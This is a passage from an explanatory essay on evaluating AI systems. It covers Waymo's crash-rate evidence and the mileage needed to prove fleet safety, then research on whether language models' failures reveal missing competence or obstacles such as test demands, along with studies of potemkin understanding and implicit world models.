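In another unexplained crash later that month, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that the system was on.

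### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers have compared how often its cars and human drivers crash, a comparison that the incidents above don't provide. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers driverless trips up to January 2025. They divided the number of Waymo crashes in the reports that NHTSA requires by the mileage that the company publishes, then compared the result with human crash rates for the same cities, road types and vehicle types.

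Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the study's 11 crash types.

Waymo's own more recent figures are similar. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times) cites data from 170 million miles, over which Waymo claims to be 13 times safer than people in crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, November 2026) reports the company's latest claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury.

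Waymo has an interest in these results, but outsiders can check much of the work because the crash reports are public. NPR notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. These two sources are not fully independent, since the newsletter's author, Timothy B. Lee, has also written about Waymo's crashes for Ars Technica. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) separately analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put more cars on the road.

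The human benchmark is a more serious difficulty. It includes drunk and exhausted drivers and many old cars without automatic emergency braking. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. The benchmark also depends on estimates of how many human crashes are never reported to the police, since companies have to report even minor collisions that two human drivers might settle between themselves.

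The study also doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safe on freeways, because its data end ten months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. A system with a low crash rate on city streets could still have a serious weakness in freeway construction zones.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues that a low crash rate does not prove fewer deaths and that a good average is not enough. He says companies must also avoid negligent driving and must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups such as pedestrians. The pedestrian figures suggest that Waymo has not shifted risk onto pedestrians overall, but they don't show whether it has done so for a smaller group, such as road workers or children near schools.

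A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 illustrates the difference between reacting well and driving cautiously. A student got out of a car near an elementary school and hurried across the road from between two queuing vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). In Education Week (2026), Waymo cites how much the car slowed before the impact as evidence that its system makes driving safer. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at drop-off time. The car may have braked faster than a person could, but a careful driver might already have slowed down.

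### How many miles would prove a fleet safe

Injury crashes are frequent enough to allow a comparison, but deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it causes no more deaths than people do. It used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

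If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is:

P(no deaths) = exp(−r × n)

To have 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human one, this probability must be at most 5% for a fleet exactly as dangerous as people. Otherwise, a spotless record could too easily be luck. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(20) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

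A fleet driving two million miles a week would need more than two and a half years to provide enough evidence that it is safer than human drivers. A perfect record over 170 million miles would not be enough, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 16% chance of achieving it.

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. The human rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison must count the fleet's deaths the same way. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human rate includes deaths in similar crashes.

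Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence. A much safer fleet would need far fewer miles. Reported injuries are more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it was no worse than people by driving 3.9 million miles without one. Waymo can therefore have strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths.

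These figures also depend on which human fatality rate is used for comparison. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every kind of road in the country. If human drivers caused only 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles on the streets where a fleet operates, the required distance would rise from 275 million to about 500 million miles.

The assumption of a constant rate is even harder to satisfy, because companies keep changing the software. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus behaviour into a fleet that had already driven more than 100 million miles, but with software that predicted other road users' intentions differently. Companies could not update the software if they had to test every release over hundreds of millions of miles, so engineers have to rely partly on simulation and on arguments about which changes could affect safety.

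### Fewer crashes and unfamiliar mistakes

A fleet can have a much lower crash rate than people and still be worse than they are in particular situations. Suppose people have 3 injury crashes per million miles in every situation. A fleet has 0.5 in ordinary driving and 30 in unusual situations, which make up 0.1% of its miles. Its overall rate is:

0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 30 ≈ 0.53

The fleet's overall rate is 82% below the human rate, even though the fleet is ten times as dangerous as people in the unusual situations. But on a day when a storm raises the share of miles driven in those situations to 10%, the fleet's rate rises to 3.45, slightly above people's.

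This pattern is plausible because people and driving systems tend to crash for different reasons. People look at their phones, drink, get tired and drive too fast. A driving system doesn't get tired, and its sensors cover every direction continuously, so it can avoid many of the most common human crashes. Its errors come partly from situations that its designers or training data didn't cover adequately, such as cones that close a freeway lane.

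Many of these errors never appear in crash statistics. For example, Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour behind the school-bus recall. The system may also have seemed reliable when measured by encounters, since Waymo says that its cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the 12 citations amount to fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. The true failure rate was probably higher, because many encounters don't involve a stopped bus and some violations go unnoticed.

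Shared software also makes a fleet's errors cluster. Seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes on the same day because they all ran the same system, whereas when one person misreads a row of cones, other drivers may still read it correctly. Seven such errors at one site count the same in a rate averaged over millions of miles as seven spread across a year, but road crews and emergency services may find the cluster much harder to manage.

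The same property makes repairs faster. Waymo replaced the school-bus software in more than 3,000 cars within 12 days, whereas each human driver has to learn from experience separately. It is harder to establish whether an update fixes the wider weakness or only the reported cases. The November 2026 incidents on Route 101 came after an update meant to improve the recognition of freeway construction zones in general.

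## When a failure shows a lack of competence

When a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026, it had first stopped correctly, and it left because a remote agent gave the wrong answer to its question about the bus. The violation is therefore weak evidence that the driving software can't handle school buses. To conclude from a failure that a system lacks a capacity, one needs three premises:

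1. The system failed the task.
2. The task requires the capacity.
3. Nothing else prevented the system from succeeding.

### Testing the premises

A system may not have failed if the answer key is wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning and recruited 117 people to answer them. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they matched 45% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The answer key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model that agreed with them would be marked wrong. Some of the disagreement may come from the format,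 because people rated each option with a slider instead of choosing one.

Whether a failure shows a lack of competence also depends on which system failed. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a bare language model from an agent, which adds code that stores notes, calls tools and checks answers. In one of the book's examples, a model failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but played reasonably once explicit steps for reasoning and verification were added. The earlier failure therefore applies only to the model without those steps.

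The second premise, that the task requires the capacity, is false if the task measures something else. Most of the padded word problems in the 2026 re-test of Apple's study had clauses that could plausibly matter, so a wrong answer often reflected a different reading of the question. Even if the premise is true, a failure may not show that the capacity is missing. Riding a bicycle requires balance, but someone with perfect balance may still fall off. A failure counts against the capacity only if having the capacity would have been enough to succeed, given everything else the task demands.

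That is why most disputes are about the third premise. For example, people easily overlook one demand of the mirror test for animals. Experimenters put a red mark on an animal's body, place the animal in front of a mirror, and watch whether it tries to remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself but doesn't care about the mark will fail.

Some researchers infer from a few networks' failures that a whole type of network is unsuited to a skill. In 2018, Kim and others found that networks of up to six layers struggled to learn whether two shapes in a picture were the same. They concluded that feedback mechanisms, such as attention and working memory in human vision, were probably important for such tasks. Funke and colleagues then took a standard 50-layer network, which had no feedback and had already learned to classify photographs, and trained it on the task. It did well after 28,000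 pictures, whereas the earlier study had used a million. The earlier failure was therefore due to the smaller networks and how they were trained.

### The reverse inference

The reverse argument is that because a system succeeded, and only a system with the capacity could have succeeded, it has the capacity. Memorisation and shortcuts make the second premise false. *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the example of a model that adds by looking up memorised answers. A table of the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers would score 100% on any test of adding two such numbers but fail on four-digit numbers.

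Success and failure can both be evidence about whether a system has a capacity. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the result would occur with and without the capacity. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having the capacity, and any system without it always fails. If obstacles make capable systems fail 5% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the capacity is missing to 95%. If obstacles make them fail half the time, a failure raises it only to 67%.

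Suppose capable systems pass a test 95% of the time, and a shortcut lets half of incapable systems pass too. A success then raises the probability that a system is capable from 50% to only 66%. If only 1% of incapable systems could pass, a success would raise it to 99%. Removing shortcuts therefore makes successes more informative, as removing obstacles does for failures.

### From grammar to machines

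The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance central to his field in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar. Performance is what the speaker does with that knowledge, which also depends on memory, distraction and slips of the tongue. Someone who loses track of a long spoken sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar, and will usually understand the same sentence on paper.

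Psychologists distinguish competence from performance in children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He recommended that experimenters give machines human limits, give people machine-like limits, or design a different task for each that measures the same capacity. People and machines differ in such things as memory, so a perfect match may be impossible, and scores can still differ when competence is similar.

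Researchers disagree about what competence would be in a language model. Hu and Levy, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), identify it with the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, and treat the model's answers to prompts as performance. Millière replies that the effect of a poor method of questioning isn't quite what Chomsky meant by performance. He finds a closer parallel to Chomsky's distinction in a network that represents a grammatical feature internally but doesn't always use it to produce its output, or in which several mechanisms compete to determine the output.

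Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "knowledge", which might seem to apply only to people. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions make the distinction usable for machines, but only if someone can specify the ideal conditions.

### Auxiliary demands

The first error Millière and Rathkopf describe is assuming that a failure always indicates a missing capacity. They argue that researchers apply Chomsky's distinction to language models almost exclusively to discount successes. They identify three kinds of obstacle that can make a capable model fail.

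A test's auxiliary demands can make a model fail even if it has the competence being tested. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank tested grammar by showing a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking it to reply with the number of the better one. They also measured directly which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the direct measure, which suggests that some could tell the sentences apart but couldn't report the difference when asked.

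Hu and Frank found similar gaps in predicting words, completing analogies and answering trick questions. For analogies and trick questions, choosing between given answers was easier than producing one. The gaps were larger in models with fewer weights and less training data. A skill can therefore seem to emerge as models grow when they have only become better at following the test's instructions.

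Those models are now outdated, and current chatbots can easily reply with "1" or "2". Requiring a set format still matters for base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Citing a 2026 study by Kouwenhoven and others, van Duijn and colleagues write that a base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

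A second obstacle is too little computation. Pfau and colleagues (2024) gave transformers lists of numbers and asked whether any three added up to zero. The models answered perfectly if they could first write a row of dots, but did no better than a baseline if they had to answer at once. The dots contain no hint about the solution, so they can only have given the network more steps to calculate. Newer models also gain from extra computation. GPT-5.4, for example, did better on the ordering task when it reasoned for longer.

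The third kind is interference inside the network. Researchers have trained small transformers on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. A general method of calculation forms while the network still contains memorised answers to particular sums. Until further training removes these memorised answers, they disrupt the network's results on new sums, so it fails despite containing a working method.

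Researchers can disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models matched or beat the average person at letter analogies, such as "if abc becomes abe, what does mno become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count letter positions, which the models of the time did badly without running code. Mitchell answered that people solve these problems without counting. Millière and Rathkopf side mostly with Webb, because people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, but they can look back at it as often as they like. Both sides could be partly right. A model that solves the problems only when a program does the counting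 can find the analogy but can't yet apply it unaided to an unfamiliar order.

### Comparing people and models fairly

Obstacles distort a comparison most when only one side faces them. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled nested sentences better than language models did. In such sentences, another clause separates a verb from the noun it must agree with, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences.

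Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, repeated the test with a few solved examples in the prompt, much less help than the people had received. Large models then did at least as well as people, including on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen in the test. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people might have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences before they had practised. The models in both studies are long out of date, but unequal preparation can still distort comparisons between models and people.

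The choice of test items can be just as unfair. Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered the share of people who recognised it by 71 percentage points on average, but the drop for computer vision systems was only 14 points. They concluded that people recognise objects using critical features that machines lack.

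Funke and colleagues noticed that people's responses had determined where the cropping stopped. When they used a network's responses instead, the network's recognition dropped by 99 points. The network and people relied on different small details, but both had a sharp limit. By the original reasoning, people's poor results on crops chosen for a machine would mean that people lacked something critical for recognition.

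Such comparisons tend to ignore that people make mistakes too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls it "anthropofabulation" when researchers judge other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. Millière gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a network while excusing human errors as slips. Researchers should either excuse slips in both people and models or count them against both.

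### Strategies that people don't use

The second error Millière and Rathkopf describe is dismissing a model's success because the model reached it in a way humans wouldn't. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if nobody would use that method on paper. Its competence depends on whether the method carries over to new cases. A lookup table fails because it covers too few cases, and it would still fail if people added by using tables.

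This criterion doesn't always favour the models. van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and others, which found that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, each for a narrow pattern of numbers. A collection of narrow rules may have gaps, which is a better reason to doubt the models' competence than the fact that their method differs from the one taught in school.

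Millière and Rathkopf set three conditions for attributing a system's failure to something other than a lack of competence. Without such conditions, a defender of hidden competence could excuse any failure by naming another obstacle. The demand blamed for the failure must actually lower performance, and it must be independent of the capacity in question. The cause of the failure must also lie outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. Researchers can investigate all three conditions by removing the demand or examining the network.

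Some excuses fail these tests. Too little search does not explain KataGo's losses, because it still lost most of its games when it searched very heavily. The value network that accounts for much of its strength also wrongly rates the doomed ring as safe. Together, these findings make it unlikely that KataGo has the relevant competence and something else is obstructing it. Untested excuses deserve no credit, and a defender who adds a new one each time the last fails a test is no longer making an empirical claim.

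### What counts as trying

*What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The idea comes from how we ordinarily talk about people, since we say that a pianist can play the piano even while asleep. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) similarly treats abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", or tendencies to succeed in a range of circumstances. On either account, a chatbot that refuses to write a fraudulent email may still be capable of writing one.

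It is hard to tell whether a language model's failure shows a lack of competence, because models have no obvious equivalent of trying. Testers instead use better prompts, extra training or tools, but any of these can supply the skill rather than reveal it. If any amount of training were allowed, a network with random weights would count as capable of everything it could learn, even though being able to learn a skill is different from having it.

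A reasonable limit on help from a prompt is that it should not include what the model is supposed to work out. An instruction to reason step by step is within this limit because it contains nothing about the particular question. The follow-up prompt in the SaliTrap study exceeded it by telling models that the request had an impossible premise, which they were supposed to notice themselves.

When a model succeeds only after extra training, the amount of information in that training helps show whether the model already had the skill. The answers to 20 yes-or-no examples carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick one rule out of about a million. If such brief training makes a model succeed on thousands of varied new problems, most of the skill was probably there before. Thousands of worked solutions, however, could teach the procedure from scratch. A useful control is to give the same help to a model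 known to lack the skill. If that model improves as much, the help is supplying the skill.

Using a tool counts against a capability only when the tool does what the test is meant to measure. A calculator invalidates a test of arithmetic but not a test of planning an experiment. Some philosophers would count the tool as part of the system. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a notebook someone reliably consults can be part of that person's memory. A model that always has a calculator might be good at arithmetic in the same sense, but the skill would belong to the model and calculator together.

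The right limit on help also depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to find out whether criminals could misuse a model should allow all the prompting, training and tools available to criminals. A hospital needs to know how well the model performs with the help its own staff will give it.

### Five checks on one failure

In a classic test of whether children understand that other people can be mistaken, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves. While he is away, someone moves it to a green cupboard. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it. If a language model answers "green", it may lack the capacity to keep track of beliefs, or something else may have prevented it from answering correctly.

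The easiest check is to reword the task with different names, objects and phrasing, and to add a version in which Maxi watches the move, so that "green" is correct. If the model errs in only one phrasing, that phrasing probably caused the error. If it answers "green" in every version, it seems to be reporting where the chocolate is, as a model without the capacity would.

In a third version, the cupboards have transparent doors, so Maxi can see the chocolate when he returns. A model that had memorised the classic answer would wrongly choose "blue", but a model that keeps track of beliefs and overlooks what Maxi can see through the doors would make the same mistake. The tester should therefore ask separately about what he can see. Van Duijn and colleagues report that leading models match people on many tests of this kind, but that simple changes to the format still disrupt their answers.

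Measuring probabilities directly tests a model without asking it a question. The tester lets the model continue the sentence "Maxi will look in the cupboard that is" and compares the probabilities of "blue" and "green". One comparison isn't enough, because a model may give "green" a higher probability just because the story mentioned it last. Suppose "blue" gets 6% and "green" 8% when Maxi is away, but 1% and 12% when he watches. "Green" is more probable both times, but the ratio of "green" to "blue" rises from about 1.3 to 12. That would show that the model is somewhat sensitive to what Maxi saw, but not enough to produce the right answer when he is away. If the ratio didn't change, that would support the conclusion that the model lacks the capacity. The check requires access to the probabilities, which is one reason Hu and Levy recommend open models for research.

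In light fine-tuning, the tester trains the model on a few solved stories and then tests it on different ones, for example about a person with an outdated train timetable. Success on the new stories would suggest that the capacity was mostly in place. Success only on stories about cupboards could mean that the model had learned to name the first place mentioned. Continued failure would be weaker evidence of incompetence than it seems, since the two-layer networks that failed at multiplication could represent the procedure but didn't find it in ordinary training. Fine-tuning can also change the capacity it is meant to reveal. Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that models represent beliefs more reliably after training to follow instructions.

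Internal analysis looks for the belief in the network's activations. Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the activations of two models with about seven billion weights each, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The classifiers could separately identify what the character believed and what was actually true. But a classifier may compute the answer itself or find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations in the directions the classifiers had found. This changed the models' answers, even on belief tasks that the classifiers had not been trained on.

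If the model that answered "green" turned out to represent Maxi's belief correctly, it would have failed in getting from that representation to the answer. If the classifier found nothing, the model might lack the capacity, or the researchers might have looked for it in the wrong form. In a network trained on the board game Othello, simple classifiers recovered the board only after researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Bortoletto and colleagues found an intermediate case, in which models represented the true state of affairs stably but their representations of a character's belief changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. Such a model has part of the capacity, and a better test format would not supply the rest.

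Matched human controls test whether the question is clear. People should read the same text as the model, with the same instructions and number of examples, and the tester should score their answers in the same way. If many people also answer "green", the story is probably unclear. If nearly all answer "blue", the story is clear to people and the gap in performance is real. The gap could still come from a demand that is hard only for the model, which the other four checks can detect. Equal scores would not show that people and models track beliefs in the same way, since language models need several orders of magnitude more text than a child hears before they begin to pass such tests.

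## What the failures are taken to show about machine understanding

A wrong answer about Maxi's chocolate is evidence about a single capacity, but many researchers use the whole pattern of successes and failures to judge whether deep learning systems understand anything. Some hold that the systems match patterns without understanding, some that they understand concepts only in fragments, and some that they have real but non-human competence.

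Any of these views can be about current models or about all neural networks. A failure by a current model is direct evidence about that model, but only weak evidence about what a network with a different design or training could learn.

### Pattern matching without understanding

The argument for this view has two premises:

1. Someone who understands a rule can apply it to any suitable content, including unfamiliar content.
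2. Neural networks succeed only when the content resembles their training data.

If both are true, neural networks have learned patterns in their data and not the rules behind them.

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, is a classic defence of the first premise. They argued that thought has systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think others with the same parts and a related structure. A person who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They explained this by proposing that the mind combines symbols according to rules. A neural network can learn either sentence without the other, so its design doesn't guarantee systematicity. They argued that a network that did guarantee it would just be another way of running a symbol system.

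The psychologist Gary Marcus illustrated the second premise in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A simple network learns to copy binary numbers, but it sees only even ones, which all end in 0. People who see the same examples infer that 1111 should come out as 1111. The network answers 1110. The reason lies in how training adjusts the weights attached to an input:

change in weight = step size × error × input

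In Marcus's example, every number the network is trained to copy ends in 0, so the weights attached to the last input digit never change, and the network learns that the last output digit is always 0. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, which let a rule such as "copy x" apply to any value of x, and he has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic programs. But his example depends on the network's design. A network that used the same weights for every digit would copy 1111 correctly.

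Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their networks translated commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, the networks got nearly everything right. They then trained the networks on "jump" only by itself, along with thousands of commands using other verbs. The best network correctly translated only about 1% of new commands such as "jump twice".

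Five years later, Lake and Baroni largely solved this problem with a standard transformer. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained it on many small tasks. The words had new meanings in each task, so the network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and then combine the words. On a similar test with invented words, it did about as well as people, who were right roughly 80% of the time, and it made some of the same kinds of mistakes. It also made almost no errors on the "jump" commands, but it still failed completely when the correct answer was longer than any in its training.

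The 2023 result refutes the claim that an ordinary neural network can't generalise systematically. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces this ability, because Lake and Baroni designed the training tasks to reward it. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can also reply that systematicity in people needs an explanation that doesn't depend on such specialised training.

For current language models, the evidence for the second premise comes from failures on reworded and altered questions. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) uses adversarial tests and studies of models' internals to argue that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. Marcus treated Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* as a potentially decisive result of this kind, and his comments helped prompt *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum. Apple's study only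 weakly supports such a broad conclusion, because the errors on the Tower of Hanoi looked like slips in a known procedure.

Melanie Mitchell is more cautious in her essay in The Yale Review. She accepts that language models have learned syntax and can do much useful work. But she argues from their bizarre errors and poor generalisation that if they have world models, or internal representations of how parts of the world work, these are "not like ours". She connects the difference to learning. People seek out information, act on the world and care about the consequences, whereas a language model learns by predicting text.

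Mitchell also notes that some scholars class language models with libraries and the printing press, as technologies that give people access to what others have written. On this view, the question of understanding hardly arises, because nobody expects a library to understand its books.

Her essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on both sides of the question. In 2023 he said that a network learns a world model by predicting text, and in 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Both statements can be true if the world model is incomplete. The essay also quotes Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Their claim is about training data, not neural networks, which LeCun helped to develop. It doesn't directly cover models that also learn from pictures.

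### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet gives a different reason not to infer intelligence from high scores. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can increase it with more training data. He defines intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks.

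KataGo shows how far skill and learning efficiency can diverge. It plays Go better than a human professional, but it trained on more than 50 million games. A professional who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000, so KataGo needed nearly 700 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, which started from random weights, while people start with abilities that evolution gave them. Chollet's definition of intelligence allows for this by counting built-in knowledge against a system.

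Chollet also created ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each show a new rule through a few examples. A high score is good evidence of efficient learning only if the system hasn't practised on a great many similar puzzles.

Chollet's definition explains why skilled systems can fail on unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't imply that they understand nothing. A system may learn a rule inefficiently and still apply it correctly everywhere. Consistent success on content unlike the training data would count against the pattern-matching view, particularly if developers hadn't trained the model to handle that kind of content.

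*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave reasoning models short stories about lies, jokes, misunderstandings and other social situations. The models made no mistakes in the first five categories, and Claude answered every story question correctly when it could reason first. Some models failed a story about a double bluff. They considered that a character might be bluffing but chose another explanation that also made some sense. The psychological test behind these stories dates from 1994, so the models may have learned from published discussions of it. Results on new stories with different structures would be stronger evidence.

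### Definitions without correct use

Researchers who think models understand in fragments accept that the models have learned something real about a concept. They reason that a model with one coherent representation of the concept should be able to define it, recognise examples and produce new ones. When a model can do only one of these, they infer that it has learned separate pieces.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin by asking why exams work for people. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. Human misunderstandings are few and regular enough that a short set of questions can rule them out. If language models misunderstand a concept in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding",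 after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. These are the results for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
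| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because guessing would get half of those questions right. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate in that row only, so that a model that guessed would score 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, but it halves them in all three rows and so understates the errors in the other two tasks.

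The post's more serious objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so people also show a gap between defining a concept and using it. The post's author doubts that people would make errors as often as the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but without a baseline nobody can tell how unusual the models' overall error rates are.

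Some of the tasks also test more than the concept. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. Because the model processes tokens, not sounds, finding a rhyme partly tests abilities other than understanding the scheme. For psychological biases, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable people could disagree about such cases.

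Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether what they had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, about 1.5%. In another test, each model wrote questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and then graded answers to them. In this test, o3-mini gave unexpected grades 33% of the time and GPT-4o 23%. A model can therefore be consistent on one measure but not on another. Unexpected grades are also hard to interpret, because the fault could lie in the question, the answer or the grading.

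Other researchers found a similar gap between producing something and understanding it. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about AI-generated text or images. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the error rates are out of date.

The newest evidence concerns knowledge that a model works out but doesn't use. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on the kind of spatial puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. In attempts where an open-weight model had formed a wrong belief, the model questioned that belief in its reasoning 89.4% of the time but gave it up only 7.5% of the time. In one puzzle, a model calculated where a falling block would land, then submitted its earlier answer because it was unsure how far the block would fall. In 36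 attempts, a model reached most or all of the correct solution and rejected it, and in 86% of those it invented an observation.

### Good routes from an incoherent map

A model's knowledge of a street map can be checked exactly, whereas its understanding of a concept such as irony can't, because irony has no exact definition. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes between places, another from slightly altered versions of those routes, and a third from random walks.

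The usual test is whether the model's next turn is legal. To show why this test is weak, Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes have led to the same intersection and have the same destination, then exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A model with a coherent map should accept the same ones each time. Vafa and colleagues score this from 0 to 1 and call it compression. They also replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones, as if drivers had met detours:

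| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Altered shortest | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

When each step had a 1% chance of a detour, the model trained on the shortest routes completed only 69% of its trips. Its training routes averaged about 38 steps, and about two thirds of trips that long would have had no detour, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the trips where one occurred.

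The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

The random-walk model had the most training data, which may explain part of its advantage. But the variety of the routes probably mattered more, because the model trained on altered shortest routes had about 14 times as much data as the one trained on exact shortest routes and did no better. Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. The one trained on championship games, which, like shortest routes, leave out most of what can legally happen, did badly on the new tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. The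 one trained on artificial games did well on both.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

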